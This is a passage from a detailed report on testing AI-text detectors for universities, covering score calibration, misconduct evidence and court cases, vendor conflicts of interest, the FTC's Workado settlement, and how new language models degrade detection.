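Even a real probability depends on the texts that the vendor used to calibrate it. Suppose the vendor used equal numbers of human and AI texts. A score of 98% is then 49 times as common among AI texts as among human ones (98 ÷ 2). In a class where 10% of the essays are AI-written, the odds that an essay with this score is AI-written are 49 × 10/90, or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. If only 1% are AI-written, the probability is 33%, but the teacher still sees "98%".

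A literal probability of 100% would mean that no person could have written the text. Schnell points out that this is hard to defend for ordinary prose. It's also uncertain what produces a high score. Park and colleagues concluded from their edited manuscripts that detectors pick up a mixture of machine generation and polished language.

Foltýnek and colleagues advised vendors of text-matching tools to drop the single similarity number because institutions misuse it to decide cases. They suggested reporting the number of matching sequences, their average length, the longest one and the number of apparent synonym substitutions. A detector's report could similarly give the number of marked passages, the length of the longest, how much text it left unscored and the false positive rate for texts of that kind and length.

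Someone sorting a thousand submissions will still want a single number for each. That justifies keeping the number in the list of results, but not printing it at the top of a report that goes into a student's file.

### Tests that text-matching tools did not need

These eight criteria complete the adapted checklist:

| Criterion | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the percentage | Read the printed report without the help pages | A definition next to the number |
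| Uncertainty | Compare reports on a borderline text and a clear one | A visible difference in confidence |
| Minimum length | Submit 50 words | A refusal or a warning |
| Repeatability | Upload 60 documents twice on the same day | No changed labels |
| Version and settings | Read the printed report | Detector version, date and threshold |
| Student access | Ask the vendor what a student can see | The full report, at least after an accusation |
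| Storage | Read the contract | No storage of texts without consent |
| Comprehension | Show reports to 30 teachers | At least 24 who know what the number means |

The 2023 group noticed only by accident that results had changed. If none of 60 documents changes its label, the true rate of change is probably below 5%. The detector's version number helps the tester tell an update from random variation.

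The testers in 2020 judged the clarity of the reports themselves, but they knew far more about such software than most teachers do. A better test would give reports to teachers with no special role in misconduct cases and ask them to choose the meaning of the percentage from a list like the one above, then write down what they would do next. At least one report should contain a false positive. If 24 of 30 teachers choose correctly, the true share among similar teachers could be from about 61% to 92%, so a test of this size can reveal a badly confusing report but not a small difference between two products.

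Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, a memo to instructors at Washington State University, objects that only instructors can see Turnitin's AI result, so students can't raise a problem before their teacher does. But students who can check their essays before submission can also rewrite AI text until the score drops. Showing students the report only after a teacher raises a concern avoids this.

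The 23 criteria did not cover storage either, although Foltýnek and colleagues told teachers to get students' consent before uploading their work and warned that some vendors might pass it on to essay mills.

### Evidence when there is no source

Schnell distinguishes four claims that lie between a detector's score and a punishment: the text resembles AI writing, a model produced it, this student used the model, and doing so broke the rules. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, and a detector can help with the first two at most.

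Drafts and notes can show how an argument developed. In its *Casework note*, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, recommends asking for them. However, some honest students throw their notes away, and a dishonest student can ask a chatbot for a rough draft.

Version history is harder to invent because it records the time of each change and how much text appeared at once. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* also recommends keystroke logs and video of the writing session. But a student can type out a chatbot's answer by hand, and one who drafts in another program will seem to have pasted in the whole essay.

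An interview produces new evidence because the teacher can base each question on the last answer. Schnell suggests asking why the student chose an example, or changing an assumption and asking whether the argument still holds. A student who wrote the essay may do badly because of nerves, poor spoken English or a long delay, and one who has carefully studied a chatbot's essay may do well. Questions about the content test understanding rather than authorship, so the teacher must also ask how the student did the work.

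The ombudsman's case summaries show these limits in practice. In one, from the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), Turnitin had flagged an international student's work. The university interviewed the student, decided the answers showed too little understanding, and gave a mark of zero. It had not shared its evidence before the interview or asked how the student had worked. The student also said the long delay had affected their memory. The OIA upheld the complaint, partly because the university had relied on the interview alone.

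In a second case, the university said that a student had admitted in the interview to using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA read the transcript and found that the student had only mentioned using Google to look up synonyms. The records of the panel's hearing contained no admission either. A recording or full transcript is therefore part of the evidence. The panel had also not looked at drafts, although the university's procedures required it to ask for them. The OIA did accept a separate finding that somebody had given the student too much help.

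Interviews can also settle a case. Another student told the examiners about using AI to help write the dissertation. The student had not declared this, and the OIA rejected the complaint.

A teacher can compare the essay with the student's earlier work, but people's writing changes with the subject, the time available and practice. In one case reviewed by the OIA, an autistic student had supplied planning notes, and the university's panel compared the essay with the student's other work without sharing everything it relied on. The OIA found that the panel had read the essay properly and not just trusted the detector, but had neglected the student's evidence. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

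### How NeurIPS screened 969 papers

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. The track's 2026 rules allowed AI only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes to the text, and required authors to declare any use. The track's chairs screened the submissions with Pangram and, in June, rejected 178 of them (18.4%) (NeurIPS, 2026).

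By default, Pangram divides a text into windows of roughly 250 to 350 words and flags a window if it estimates the probability of AI text to be above 0.75. At first, it flagged every window in 273 papers, so each scored 100%. The chairs explain that this score does not mean AI wrote the whole paper, since a flagged window can also contain human-written sentences.

They therefore ran the papers again with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The smaller windows also made the detector less sensitive. Ten papers generated entirely by ChatGPT all scored at least 90% with the default windows, but only seven did with the smaller ones. A report that gives a score without the window size is therefore incomplete.

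The chairs then combined the scores with other information:

| Pangram score | Further condition | Result | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one of them scoring this high, or an author had another rejected paper | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | Authors denied using AI or made no declaration | Rejected | 22 |
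| 80% to under 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

The chairs had good reason to trust high scores. None of 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, scored 50% or more at the default setting, so the share of such papers that would score that high is probably below 1.9%. The chairs published no equivalent figure for the smaller windows.

They also had GPT-5.5 edit ten short passages in various ways, and Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits. With only ten passages, the true rate at which Pangram flags permitted edits could be as high as 26%. Karr and colleagues used a prompt that asked for heavier rewriting, and Pangram flagged most of their refined abstracts. A paper is rejected only if many of its windows are flagged, which lowers the risk, but if an author had a model polish every paragraph, Pangram could make the same error throughout the paper.

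The third row has a more serious flaw. An author who truthfully denied using AI could have a paper rejected at a score of 50%, while one who admitted using it was safe from rejection below 80% unless another rule applied. The denial is extra evidence against the author only if the detector is right. The rule about other rejected papers has a similar problem, because an error on one paper can make the chairs stricter with the next.

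The 178 rejections normally allowed no appeal, and the chairs do not describe reading those papers before rejecting them. Those who submitted the other 123 papers had until 15 June to provide a version history with three marked points: the paper before AI, the paper after the largest AI edits, and the final version. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes. A version history is much better evidence than a detector's score, but it helps only authors who kept one.

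The chairs put the burden of proof on authors because, in their view, reviewers should not have to bear the consequences of somebody else's use of AI. The OIA puts it on the university, so the student does not have to disprove the allegation. If the only penalty is rejection, the authors can submit the paper elsewhere, which makes the difference easier to defend than if the rejection becomes public or counts against their other work, as it did here.

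### Two court cases

Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, received a zero for a history essay in November 2024 after Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both put the chance of AI writing at 0%. The university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and denied his appeal.

Marber (2026), a state trial court judge, annulled the finding in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* and ordered the university to clear Newby's record, for several reasons. The professor had later written an email that undermined the accusation, and Newby had not been able to consult an adviser of his choice. The same official had also issued the decision, handled the appeal and failed to consider the two contrary results.

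The judge did not decide which detector was right, so the ruling doesn't establish that Turnitin is unreliable or that a 0% from a free website is good evidence of innocence. A committee that has to weigh a score of 100% against one of 0% needs each detector's error rates on similar essays, and Adelphi's decision-makers do not appear to have looked for them.

Five days later, the Minnesota Court of Appeals reached the opposite result in the case of Haishan Yang, a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota had expelled for using AI in an exam. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the hearing panel treated irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony as evidence, and trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing. It did not rely on AI-detection evidence. Yang had an advocate, could question witnesses and had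 known about the charges for months.

One faculty member had put the exam questions to an AI program and found its answers comparable. This is the closest either case comes to a side-by-side view, but it is weaker evidence than a matching source, because correct answers to the same exam question tend to resemble each other and a chatbot may answer differently the next time. The graders were also acting as detectors, and nobody had measured their error rate.

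Students also use detectors to challenge universities. An MBA student complained that a detector had found AI writing in dissertation feedback. The university replied that the markers had followed a standard scheme and template, and the OIA rejected the complaint.

### Screening followed by human review

Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026 but kept the text-matching software. Davis reports that a third of the university's hearings on AI misuse between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted only a detector result. Those students may have used AI, but a score alone could not prove it.

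According to the memo, a 1% false positive rate on the 148,547 pieces of work checked in autumn 2024 would mean about 1,485 wrong flags. This is slightly too high because the rate applies only to human-written work, but the true number would still be large if most students wrote their own. Traynor, a co-author of the University of Florida study, also opposed using such results in decisions that affect careers: "We really can't use them to adjudicate these decisions."

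Teachers who give up detectors will still suspect essays that sound like a chatbot, and Davis cites research in which even experienced readers wrongly identified 4% or more of human texts as AI-written. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* argues for training and responsible use rather than bans, under rules that the whole institution agrees on. Using a detector with a known error rate only to decide which essays to look at more closely may be fairer than relying on each teacher's instinct.

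The benefit of reviewing a detector's flags depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If 10% of 10,000 essays were AI-written, a detector might flag 900 of them correctly and another 90 essays wrongly. If reviewers upheld 80% of the correct flags and 20% of the wrong ones, 720 correct flags and 18 wrong ones would remain, reducing the share that are wrong from 9% to 2.4%. If only 1% of the essays were AI-written and the error rates stayed the same, review would reduce that share from 52% to 22%, which is still far too high to justify punishing students.

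These percentages apply only if the reviewers have evidence besides the score. If they see "98%" first and treat every vague answer as confirmation, they may uphold nearly all the wrong flags. A tester can measure this effect by giving reviewers flagged essays of known origin, with the writers' drafts, and showing the score to only half the reviewers.

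## Vendor conflicts of interest and how to limit them

Testers can be biased too, because they often depend on vendors for accounts or sponsorship, and a vendor earns more if its product does well. The 2020 and 2023 tests both had such ties, and both articles declared them.

### Where a vendor can affect a result

| Point of influence | 2020 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | 20 of 63 vendors agreed; one withdrew after the upload | Free tools needed no permission; two vendors supplied logins |
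| Access | Free accounts for every tool | Free public tools, plus the two logins |
| Knowing about the test | Vendors knew the method but not the upload dates | Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck.org knew |
| Comment before publication | Vendors received a draft | None reported |
| Sponsorship | Four vendors sponsored conferences that some authors helped organise | Two vendors sponsored such a conference |
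| Testing its own product | None reported | Compilatio had published its own comparison |
| Referral fees | None declared | None declared |

Vendors can distort a test by withdrawing after they see their results. Suppose 20 detectors each have a true false positive rate of 1%, and a tester runs 299 human texts through all of them. On average, one detector will flag none of the texts, by luck. If the other 19 vendors withdraw, the published table will show a single detector with a perfect record. Foltýnek and colleagues don't name the vendor that withdrew in 2020 or give its reasons. A tester should tell vendors beforehand that the article will name any product withdrawn after the upload.

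A vendor that recognises the tester's account could send its documents to a slower and more accurate version of the software, or have staff review doubtful cases. Nothing suggests that this happened in 2023. PlagiarismCheck.org knew about the test and received complete documents, yet it came 12th or 13th of 14, depending on the scoring method. A tester can check for special treatment by uploading the same 300 texts on the same day from the account the vendor knows and from an ordinary one. If no label differs, the true rate of difference between the accounts is probably below 1%. If many labels differ, the tester should upload the texts again from the ordinary account to see how much its results vary between uploads.

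Letting vendors comment before publication helps to catch mistakes, but in 2020 they did so privately, so readers can't see what the vendors asked for or what the group changed.

Referral fees mostly affect online reviews. A website that earns a commission when readers buy a detector through its link earns nothing from a review that recommends no detector. Many such rankings would mean little even without a commission. For example, Weber-Wulff and colleagues list an online comparison of 16 detectors that was based on three texts.

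### Sponsors near the top of both rankings

The sponsors in 2020 were Turnitin, Urkund, PlagScan and StrikePlagiarism.com, all four of which were among the five best tools on coverage. One member of the group had received an award from Turnitin in 2015. In 2023 the sponsors were Turnitin and Compilatio, which came first and second under every scoring method.

If sponsorship had nothing to do with rank, both patterns would be unlikely. There are 1,365 ways to pick four tools out of 15, and in only five of them are all four among the best five:

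5 ÷ 1,365 = 0.4%

There are 91 ways to pick two tools out of 14, and only one of these pairs takes the first two places:

1 ÷ 91 = 1.1%

It would be wrong to multiply the two probabilities, because Turnitin appears in both tests and some of the testers were the same.

Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation, but company size could explain the pattern without bias, because a large company can afford both better software and a conference sponsorship. Five of the 15 vendors in 2020 reported having at least 500 institutional customers: the four sponsors and Unicheck. Unicheck had the lowest coverage of the five, but the one non-sponsor would have a one-in-five chance of coming last even if sponsorship made no difference, so this is weak evidence of bias.

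The 0.4% also depends on a very small gap. Averaged over the eight languages, Turnitin scored 2.48 and PlagiarismCheck.org, which was not a sponsor, scored 2.41. If they had changed places, three of the four sponsors would have been in the top five, and the probability of at least three being there by chance is 7.7%. The raters used their own judgement to score the reports and knew which product each one came from, so slight leniency towards Turnitin could have produced the gap, and slight harshness could have narrowed it.

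The raters had much less freedom in 2023, when a detector's percentage usually determined its label. One exception involved a sponsor, Compilatio, whose "NaN% reliability" result the group counted as a correct detection. If the group had counted it as unclear, Compilatio would have tied for second place under the strict and lenient methods and stayed second under the other two. Compilatio had no special access, since the group used its free version.

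The overall results were unfavourable in both years, even for the sponsors' tools. If sponsorship had any effect, it was to improve a sponsor's place in the ranking. Turnitin used its ranking in its publicity.

Both articles state that the ties did not influence the research. Readers can't verify this, but the testers could have made it easier to believe by keeping conference organisers away from the sponsors' results. In 2020 all the authors evaluated reports. In 2023 Foltýnek, one of the two organisers among the authors, prepared the statistics with a colleague. Three of the 2023 authors were also on the editorial board of the journal that published the article, and Foltýnek was guest editor of its special issue on AI. The article notes that board members could not review it.

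### Vendors' own accuracy figures

Weber-Wulff and colleagues found four companies that each claimed to have the best detector on the market. Under strict scoring, Compilatio came 2nd, Go Winston 5th, GPTZero 8th and Content at Scale last.

A vendor can get a flattering figure without falsifying anything by choosing easy texts. Compilatio compared 11 detectors, including its own, on 50 human texts and 75 texts from two chatbots. The detectors correctly classified 78% to 98% of the human texts and 56% to 88% of the AI texts. These results are close to the 2023 group's results for undisguised writing, but the group also tested edited and paraphrased AI texts, most of which the average tool missed.

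The same difference appears in newer tests. According to Karr and colleagues, Pangram and GPTZero both advertise false positive rates below 1%. Independent evidence supports this for ordinary English prose, since neither detector flagged any human passage in Epoch AI's test or any older abstract in Karr and colleagues' test.

Pangram missed 19% of Gemini's versions of the older abstracts, and GPTZero missed 44%. These figures combine abstracts that Gemini wrote from scratch with human abstracts that it only reworded. Both detectors caught the abstracts written from scratch far more often.

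A vendor can change its headline figure by changing the mix of texts it tests. If a detector misses 1% of plainly prompted texts and 10% of imitations, roughly the rates in Epoch AI's test, it misses about 1.5% overall when 5% of the texts are imitations and 5.5% when half are. Both figures would be correct. A buyer who sees "99% accurate" should ask which texts the vendor tested, how many, and at what threshold. Jabarian and Imas note that published claims are hard to verify because they often rest on private data and a single threshold.

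Vendors also cite independent research selectively. *Yes, AI detection can be accurate* (Roitman, 2025), a post on Pangram's website, cites Jabarian and Imas's conclusion in Pangram's favour. The post quotes the study fairly but uses it to argue that universities should reconsider detectors, although the study included no student essays. It also misnames Alex Imas as "Alex Emi", apparently confusing him with Pangram's chief technology officer, Bradley Emi.

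Other evidence in the post is weaker. Within 12 hours of GPT-5's release, Pangram's co-founder announced that Pangram was the only detector that could reliably recognise the model's writing without special training. The post gives no sample size or error rate for this claim, and no results for competitors. It also quotes praise from Qwoted, which had just built Pangram into its service, but a customer's satisfaction doesn't show how accurate the detector is.

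Roitman is right, however, that the 2023 results are a poor guide to current products. A vendor's interest in a claim is a reason to check it against other evidence, and independent tests support this one.

### The Workado case

In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against misleading advertising, announced a settlement with Workado, formerly called Content at Scale. The company's website had advertised 98% accuracy, and in some places 98.3%, but its detector had flagged none of the 36 AI texts in 2023.

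According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado neither built nor trained the model behind its detector. Students in Norway developed it for an undergraduate thesis and made it freely available. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. But Workado told customers that its detector was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia, and that it recognised text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4. It sold the detector mainly for marketing copy and similar prose, and did not test it on such texts.

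The students had tested their model on several kinds of text and published all the results:

| What the students measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on non-academic text, human and AI together | 74.5% |
| Share of non-academic AI text caught | 53.2% |

Workado advertised the first figure to people who needed the other two.

The FTC's announcement wrongly gives the detector's accuracy on general text as 53%, and an FTC official said it "did no better than a coin toss". The 53.2% is the share of AI text that the detector caught. If that figure and the 74.5% come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector classified about 96% of the human texts correctly (2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8), whereas a coin toss would get about half of them right. The complaint is more accurate, since it compares the detector to a coin toss only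 on AI text.

The announcement also refers to "independent testing". The students were independent of Workado, but they were testing their own model. To their credit, they published the bad results along with the good one.

The complaint doesn't explain why the detector missed everything in March 2023. Workado's page from that October describes an upgrade, so the 2023 group may have tested an earlier version.

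The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none. It forbids Workado to make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The company must also describe this evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). Most of the order lasts 20 years. It includes no fine, though later violations can cost up to $53,088 each. The FTC's *Decision and Order* records that Workado neither admits nor denies the allegations.

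The order binds only Workado, but a university can ask any vendor for the same evidence. A good answer would describe the test texts, the models that generated the AI-written ones, the detector version and the results for each kind of text. If the texts don't resemble student essays, the university can learn little from the accuracy figure, even if the vendor measured it honestly.

### Companies that sell both detection and rewriting

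Some companies sell a detector together with a service whose output the detector is supposed to catch. The 2020 test included two text-matching tools of this kind. Dupli Checker offered a paraphrasing tool on the same website and apparently wrote web pages for customers. Viper belonged to All Answers Limited, whose website looked to Foltýnek and colleagues like that of an essay mill, a business that sells essays to students.

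In 2016, Viper's terms stated that it would add a user's essay to its database nine months after the scan so that other students could use it for their own work. Viper later shortened the wait to three months, then removed the passage from its terms. It told the testers that it did not use any essay without the author's explicit consent.

By 2023, when a detector vendor offered a second service, it was often rewriting. Writer advised users whose text was flagged as AI to edit it until there was less "detectable AI content". From September 2023 to August 2024, Workado charged $49 a month for unlimited use of its detector, with suggested rewrites for flagged sentences. In April 2024 it promised on its website that the paid version could make AI text undetectable. Workado also sold tools for producing marketing copy with AI, so a customer could generate, check and disguise a text in one place.

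A false positive is bad for a university but can be good for a detector company that also sells rewriting, because a writer whose honest work is flagged has a reason to pay for that service. Workado presented false positives as an advantage, boasting on its page that the detector "will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic".

The company's detector may also flag fewer of the company's own rewrites than it should, since customers will check them there first. To check for this, a tester can put 60 AI texts through the company's rewriting service, then run the rewrites through its detector and two from other companies. If the other detectors flag most of the rewrites and the company's flags few, customers are paying for rewrites that mainly pass the company's own detector. This wouldn't prove intent, because the company may simply have used its detector to develop the rewriting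 service.

Testers should not send private student essays to a company that also sells or publishes essays. Publication would harm the students and make the texts useless for later tests.

### Interests on the other side

Companies that develop language models also have an interest in how well detectors perform. Some customers will find a model more useful if nobody can recognise its text as AI-written. But a reliable detector could make schools less nervous about the technology, so it is hard to predict which result a model company would prefer.

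Jabarian and Imas received some of their funding from a Google research programme, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the four models they tested. They declare no conflicts of interest. The funding had little obvious effect on the results, since Pangram recognised Gemini's texts about as well as those of the other models. It would still have been better to describe the funding as a possible conflict and let readers judge.

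OpenAI made both one of the detectors in the 2023 test, Text Classifier, and ChatGPT, which generated all the AI texts. This gave the detector no visible advantage. It ranked only eighth or ninth, and OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

Researchers who compare their own new detector with older ones are in much the same position as a vendor testing its own product. They know their own method best, choose the texts and usually need a good result to publish. Ozaman's comparison of detectors for Kazakh was useful, for example, but a buyer would want someone else to repeat it. The editing company Wordvice employs one of the researchers who tested detectors on its customers' manuscripts, and it would benefit if readers concluded that flags on edited text are meaningless.

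Testers also have opinions about detectors. Weber-Wulff had criticised detection software for many years before 2023, while Newton thinks detectors work. Each chose to emphasise tools and texts that suited a view they probably already held, and could do so without acting dishonestly.

Karr and colleagues thank Pangram for the use of its software interface in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, but their view of the subject seems to have influenced the paper more than the vendor's help did. The title is critical of detectors, and the abstract calls Gemini's edits light, although the prompt asked for more than light editing. This wording makes the detectors look worse.

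### A public test with hidden answers

A public body with no product to sell could avoid many of these problems. The closest example is a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement standards. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes how some teams generated text and others tried to detect it. NIST gave the generating teams topics, each with about 25 news articles, and asked for summaries of up to 250 words. The detection teams received a mix of unlabeled human and AI summaries and scored each between 0 and 1. NIST then compared the scores with the correct answers.

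One rule dealt directly with a conflict of interest. A team could enter both a generator and a detector in the contest, but NIST left out results in which a team's detector was tested on text from that team's generator.

Some detectors recognised the text of almost every generator, and some generators fooled most detectors. Iyer and colleagues also report that the detectors improved over the three rounds, but the number of teams fell from 11 to 8 to 6. If the weaker teams gave up, the average would have risen even if no detector got better. The six remaining teams submitted 160 sets of scores in the last round, about 27 each. A team that enters 27 variants will probably do well with one of them partly by luck, so its best result overstates how well it would do on new texts.

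The test was also only partly blind. According to a task description from NIST, the teams ran their detectors on their own computers and sent in the scores. This wouldn't stop a team from reading the summaries and correcting doubtful scores by hand. It also doesn't guarantee that a team used the same software it offers to customers.

The pilot's results aren't enough for a university to choose a detector. Its AI samples were all summaries written entirely by AI, so it didn't test AI-polished text or text that mixes human and AI writing. One of its measures was the share of AI text caught at a false positive rate of 10%. At that rate, a university that checked 3,000 honest essays would wrongly flag 300.

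NIST is preparing a second contest. Its *GenAI* schedule for 2026 lists a trial run in September and October but gives no dates yet for the two main phases. Detectors will also have to predict how many people would believe a text, which interests disinformation researchers more than universities. The teams that generate text must submit their models as a software package. If the detection teams had to do the same, NIST could run the detectors itself and nobody could adjust the scores. Commercial vendors might refuse, but NIST could then buy an ordinary subscription and test what customers get.

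### Which safeguards help most

The table ranks the safeguards by how much they would help a university that has to run a test now.

| Rank | Safeguard | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paid accounts that the vendor can't connect with the test | Refusals, withdrawals and special treatment | Bias among the testers |
| 2 | A protocol fixed in advance | Choosing texts, thresholds or winners after seeing the results | A protocol that is biased from the start |
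| 3 | Open data | Errors that nobody else can find | The errors themselves |
| 4 | Vendor comments printed with the results | Private negotiation over the text | Misleading comments |
| 5 | A blind test by a public body | Most of the above | Currently unavailable for the products universities buy |

A public test would come first if a suitable one existed.

Paid accounts rank highest because they take several decisions away from the vendor. They are also cheap. Prices in Jabarian and Imas's study work out at roughly 2 to 6 cents per passage, so the 4,340 documents in the AI and human halves of the test suggested earlier would cost about $100 to $250 per detector. Student essays are often longer than the passages in that study, but even three times as much would be little compared with the price of a campus licence. Turnitin sells only to institutions, so a university would have to test it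 through its existing licence, using an ordinary teacher's account. Some software licences restrict the publication of test results, so the tester should read the terms of use first.

The protocol should name the detectors, the kinds of text, the rule for setting thresholds and the figures that will appear in the summary. It should also say how to handle awkward cases, such as error messages and "mixed" labels. The 2020 group published its protocol while it was still uploading documents, so vendors could see what to expect. Testers can get the same protection without warning vendors if they deposit a dated copy with a library or an online registry and release it after the last upload. They can also limit the influence of their own opinions by asking a critic and a supporter of detectors to agree on the protocol before anyone sees a result.

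Two further rules take little effort. Anyone with a tie to a vendor should not help score that vendor's product. One person can also copy the detectors' results into a table under code names, so that the others score them without knowing which product is which. Hiding the names would have been difficult in 2020, when raters had to read whole reports with a recognisable layout, but it is easy with percentages and labels.

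Open data lets others measure the effect of a biased choice, though it can't prevent one. Because Weber-Wulff and colleagues published the counts for every tool, Newton could recalculate the results his own way, and readers can correct the article's error about GPTZero. If the test uses private student essays, the tester can publish each essay's length, year, subject and scores without the text.

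The tester should show vendors the results before publication, because they may spot a wrong setting or a reversed scale. The tester can give each vendor two weeks to write a comment of up to 500 words, and print it next to that vendor's results. If a comment reveals a factual error, the tester should correct the error and list the correction. If a vendor replies that its product has improved since the test, as many did in 2020, readers can see the claim and ask for evidence.

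## Running the test and repeating it

Foltýnek and colleagues collected their data from November 2018 to November 2019, and vendors told them that the tools had improved since then. Weber-Wulff had heard the same claim after all her earlier tests. It is convenient for vendors, but it is often true. Results for AI-text detectors go out of date even faster, because the language models change as well as the detectors.

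### How quickly detectors and texts change

Copyscape, one of the 15 tools in the 2020 test, now has an AI detector. Copyscape's *Release Notes* list four versions of its model between 14 July and 14 October 2025, so a test that took as long as the 2020 one could have combined results from all four versions.

Pangram (2026) released version 3.3 on 13 May, 3.3.1 on 15 May and 3.3.2 on 18 May. Version 3.3.1 changed how the software divides documents of more than 450 words, which would include most student essays. Version 3.3.2 fixed a bug and changed fewer than 3% of predictions. A university with a 0.5% cap on false positives could still exceed it if a fifth of those changes were new flags on human texts.

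An update can also improve a detector overall while making it worse on one kind of writing. Pangram reported that version 3.3 was better on text from the newest language models and on second-language English, but slightly more likely to flag human writing that had gone through Google Translate.

Students may notice such changes too. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warned that scores could differ between a draft checked before an update and the final version checked after it.

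New language models cause a different problem, because detectors may miss their text. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) found that when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Pangram labelled only 34% of abstracts written by GPT-5.4 as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it recognised nearly all those by older models. The company had reported at the time that it caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. Ren and colleagues can't fully explain the difference, but suggest that text length or their prompt may have played a part. Pangram improved markedly with version 3.3.2, about ten weeks after GPT-5.4 came out.

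Human writing also changes, though more slowly. Ren and colleagues trained a detector on abstracts from 2010 and tested it on later ones. It wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from 2010 and 27% of those from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Commercial detectors work on longer texts and make far fewer errors, but their developers face the same shortage of recent writing known to be human.

### One test with 23 language models

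Kazuki Nakajima and Takayuki Mizuno measured the effect of new model releases in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, published in October 2026. They had 23 model versions rewrite each of 4,000 abstracts from the journal *PNAS*, published between 2009 and 2018. OpenAI released 14 of these versions, Alibaba five and Meta four, all between June 2023 and August 2026. Each model reduced the abstract to bullet points, then expanded them into a new abstract.

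The researchers trained classifiers to tell the rewrites from the originals and set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of human abstracts. The classifiers in the table differ only in which models' rewrites they were trained on.

| Rewrites used for training | Situation in practice | Share of rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model being tested | The ideal case | Median 99.9% |
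| That model and its vendor's earlier ones | The detector's developer retrains on release day | Median 99.3% |
| The vendor's earlier models only | A new model has just come out | At least 85.5% for 18 of 20 models, but 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
| The vendor's oldest model only | Nobody updates the detector | Trained on GPT-4: at most 0.6% for GPT-5 and later. Trained on Qwen2.5: 86% for Qwen3.8 |

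The third row is closest to what a university gets in the weeks after a new model is released. Detection usually still worked on a new model's text, but it fell sharply for GPT-5 and Meta's Muse-Glimmer. A detector's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it still works. Detection could also fail on older models' text. Classifiers trained on the three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A retest should include texts by older models, because an update may have made the detector worse at recognising them.

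Nakajima and Mizuno looked for a warning sign in the models' vocabulary. They compared word frequencies with a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)

P and Q are the word frequencies of two models, and M is the average of P and Q. D(P, M) is the sum, over all words, of p × log₂(p ÷ m), where p and m are a word's frequencies in P and M. The divergence is 0 if the two models use every word equally often and 1 if they share no words. The larger the divergence between two models, the worse a classifier trained on one model's text did on the other's (the rank correlation was −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer also differed most in vocabulary from their vendors' earlier models.

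A tester can calculate this measure from sample texts without running a detector. But the study had only two collapses and proposes no cut-off, so the measure is better for deciding which new model to test first than for deciding whether a test is necessary.

Covering every model at once also had drawbacks. When the researchers ran 23 classifiers and counted a flag from any of them, they caught at least 98.6% of every model's rewrites but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single classifier trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A university that runs several detectors and acts on any flag would accumulate false positives too.

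### How Pangram did

The researchers also ran Pangram 3.3.2 on 5,000 of the human abstracts and on 400 rewrites by each model. It flagged one human abstract, a false positive rate of 0.02%, but labelled about 32% of the rewrites fully human.

| Rewrites | Missed |
|---|---|
| Health sciences | 45.2% |
| Life sciences | 33.4% |
| Physical sciences | 31.4% |
| Social sciences | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 (lowest of the 23 models) | 6.5% |
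| Muse-Glimmer (highest) | 79.8% |

The figure for health sciences comes from only 40 original abstracts, so it is less certain than the others. The gap between models is much larger. GPT-5 fooled the researchers' own classifiers when those classifiers were trained only on earlier models, but Pangram's developers had nine months to train on it. Muse-Glimmer came out 12 weeks after Pangram 3.3.2. A model's age doesn't explain the whole pattern, though, because the miss rates showed no significant relationship with release dates.

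The same version of Pangram had caught all 297 plainly prompted passages in Epoch AI's test, so the type of text probably matters a lot. A rewritten abstract keeps the human author's content, and some universities would call it AI-assisted. The *PNAS* abstracts had also been public for years, so Pangram may have trained on some of them. The study included no models from Anthropic or Google.

Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, so nobody can now repeat the measurement, and a university choosing a detector today has to test its successor, Pangram 4. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026) reports the company's claim that Pangram 4 misses a sixth as many AI texts and wrongly flags one human document in 24,000.

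### The procedure in order

1. **Fix the protocol.** Finish it before the first upload, including how the results will decide the purchase, and set up accounts that vendors can't connect with the test.
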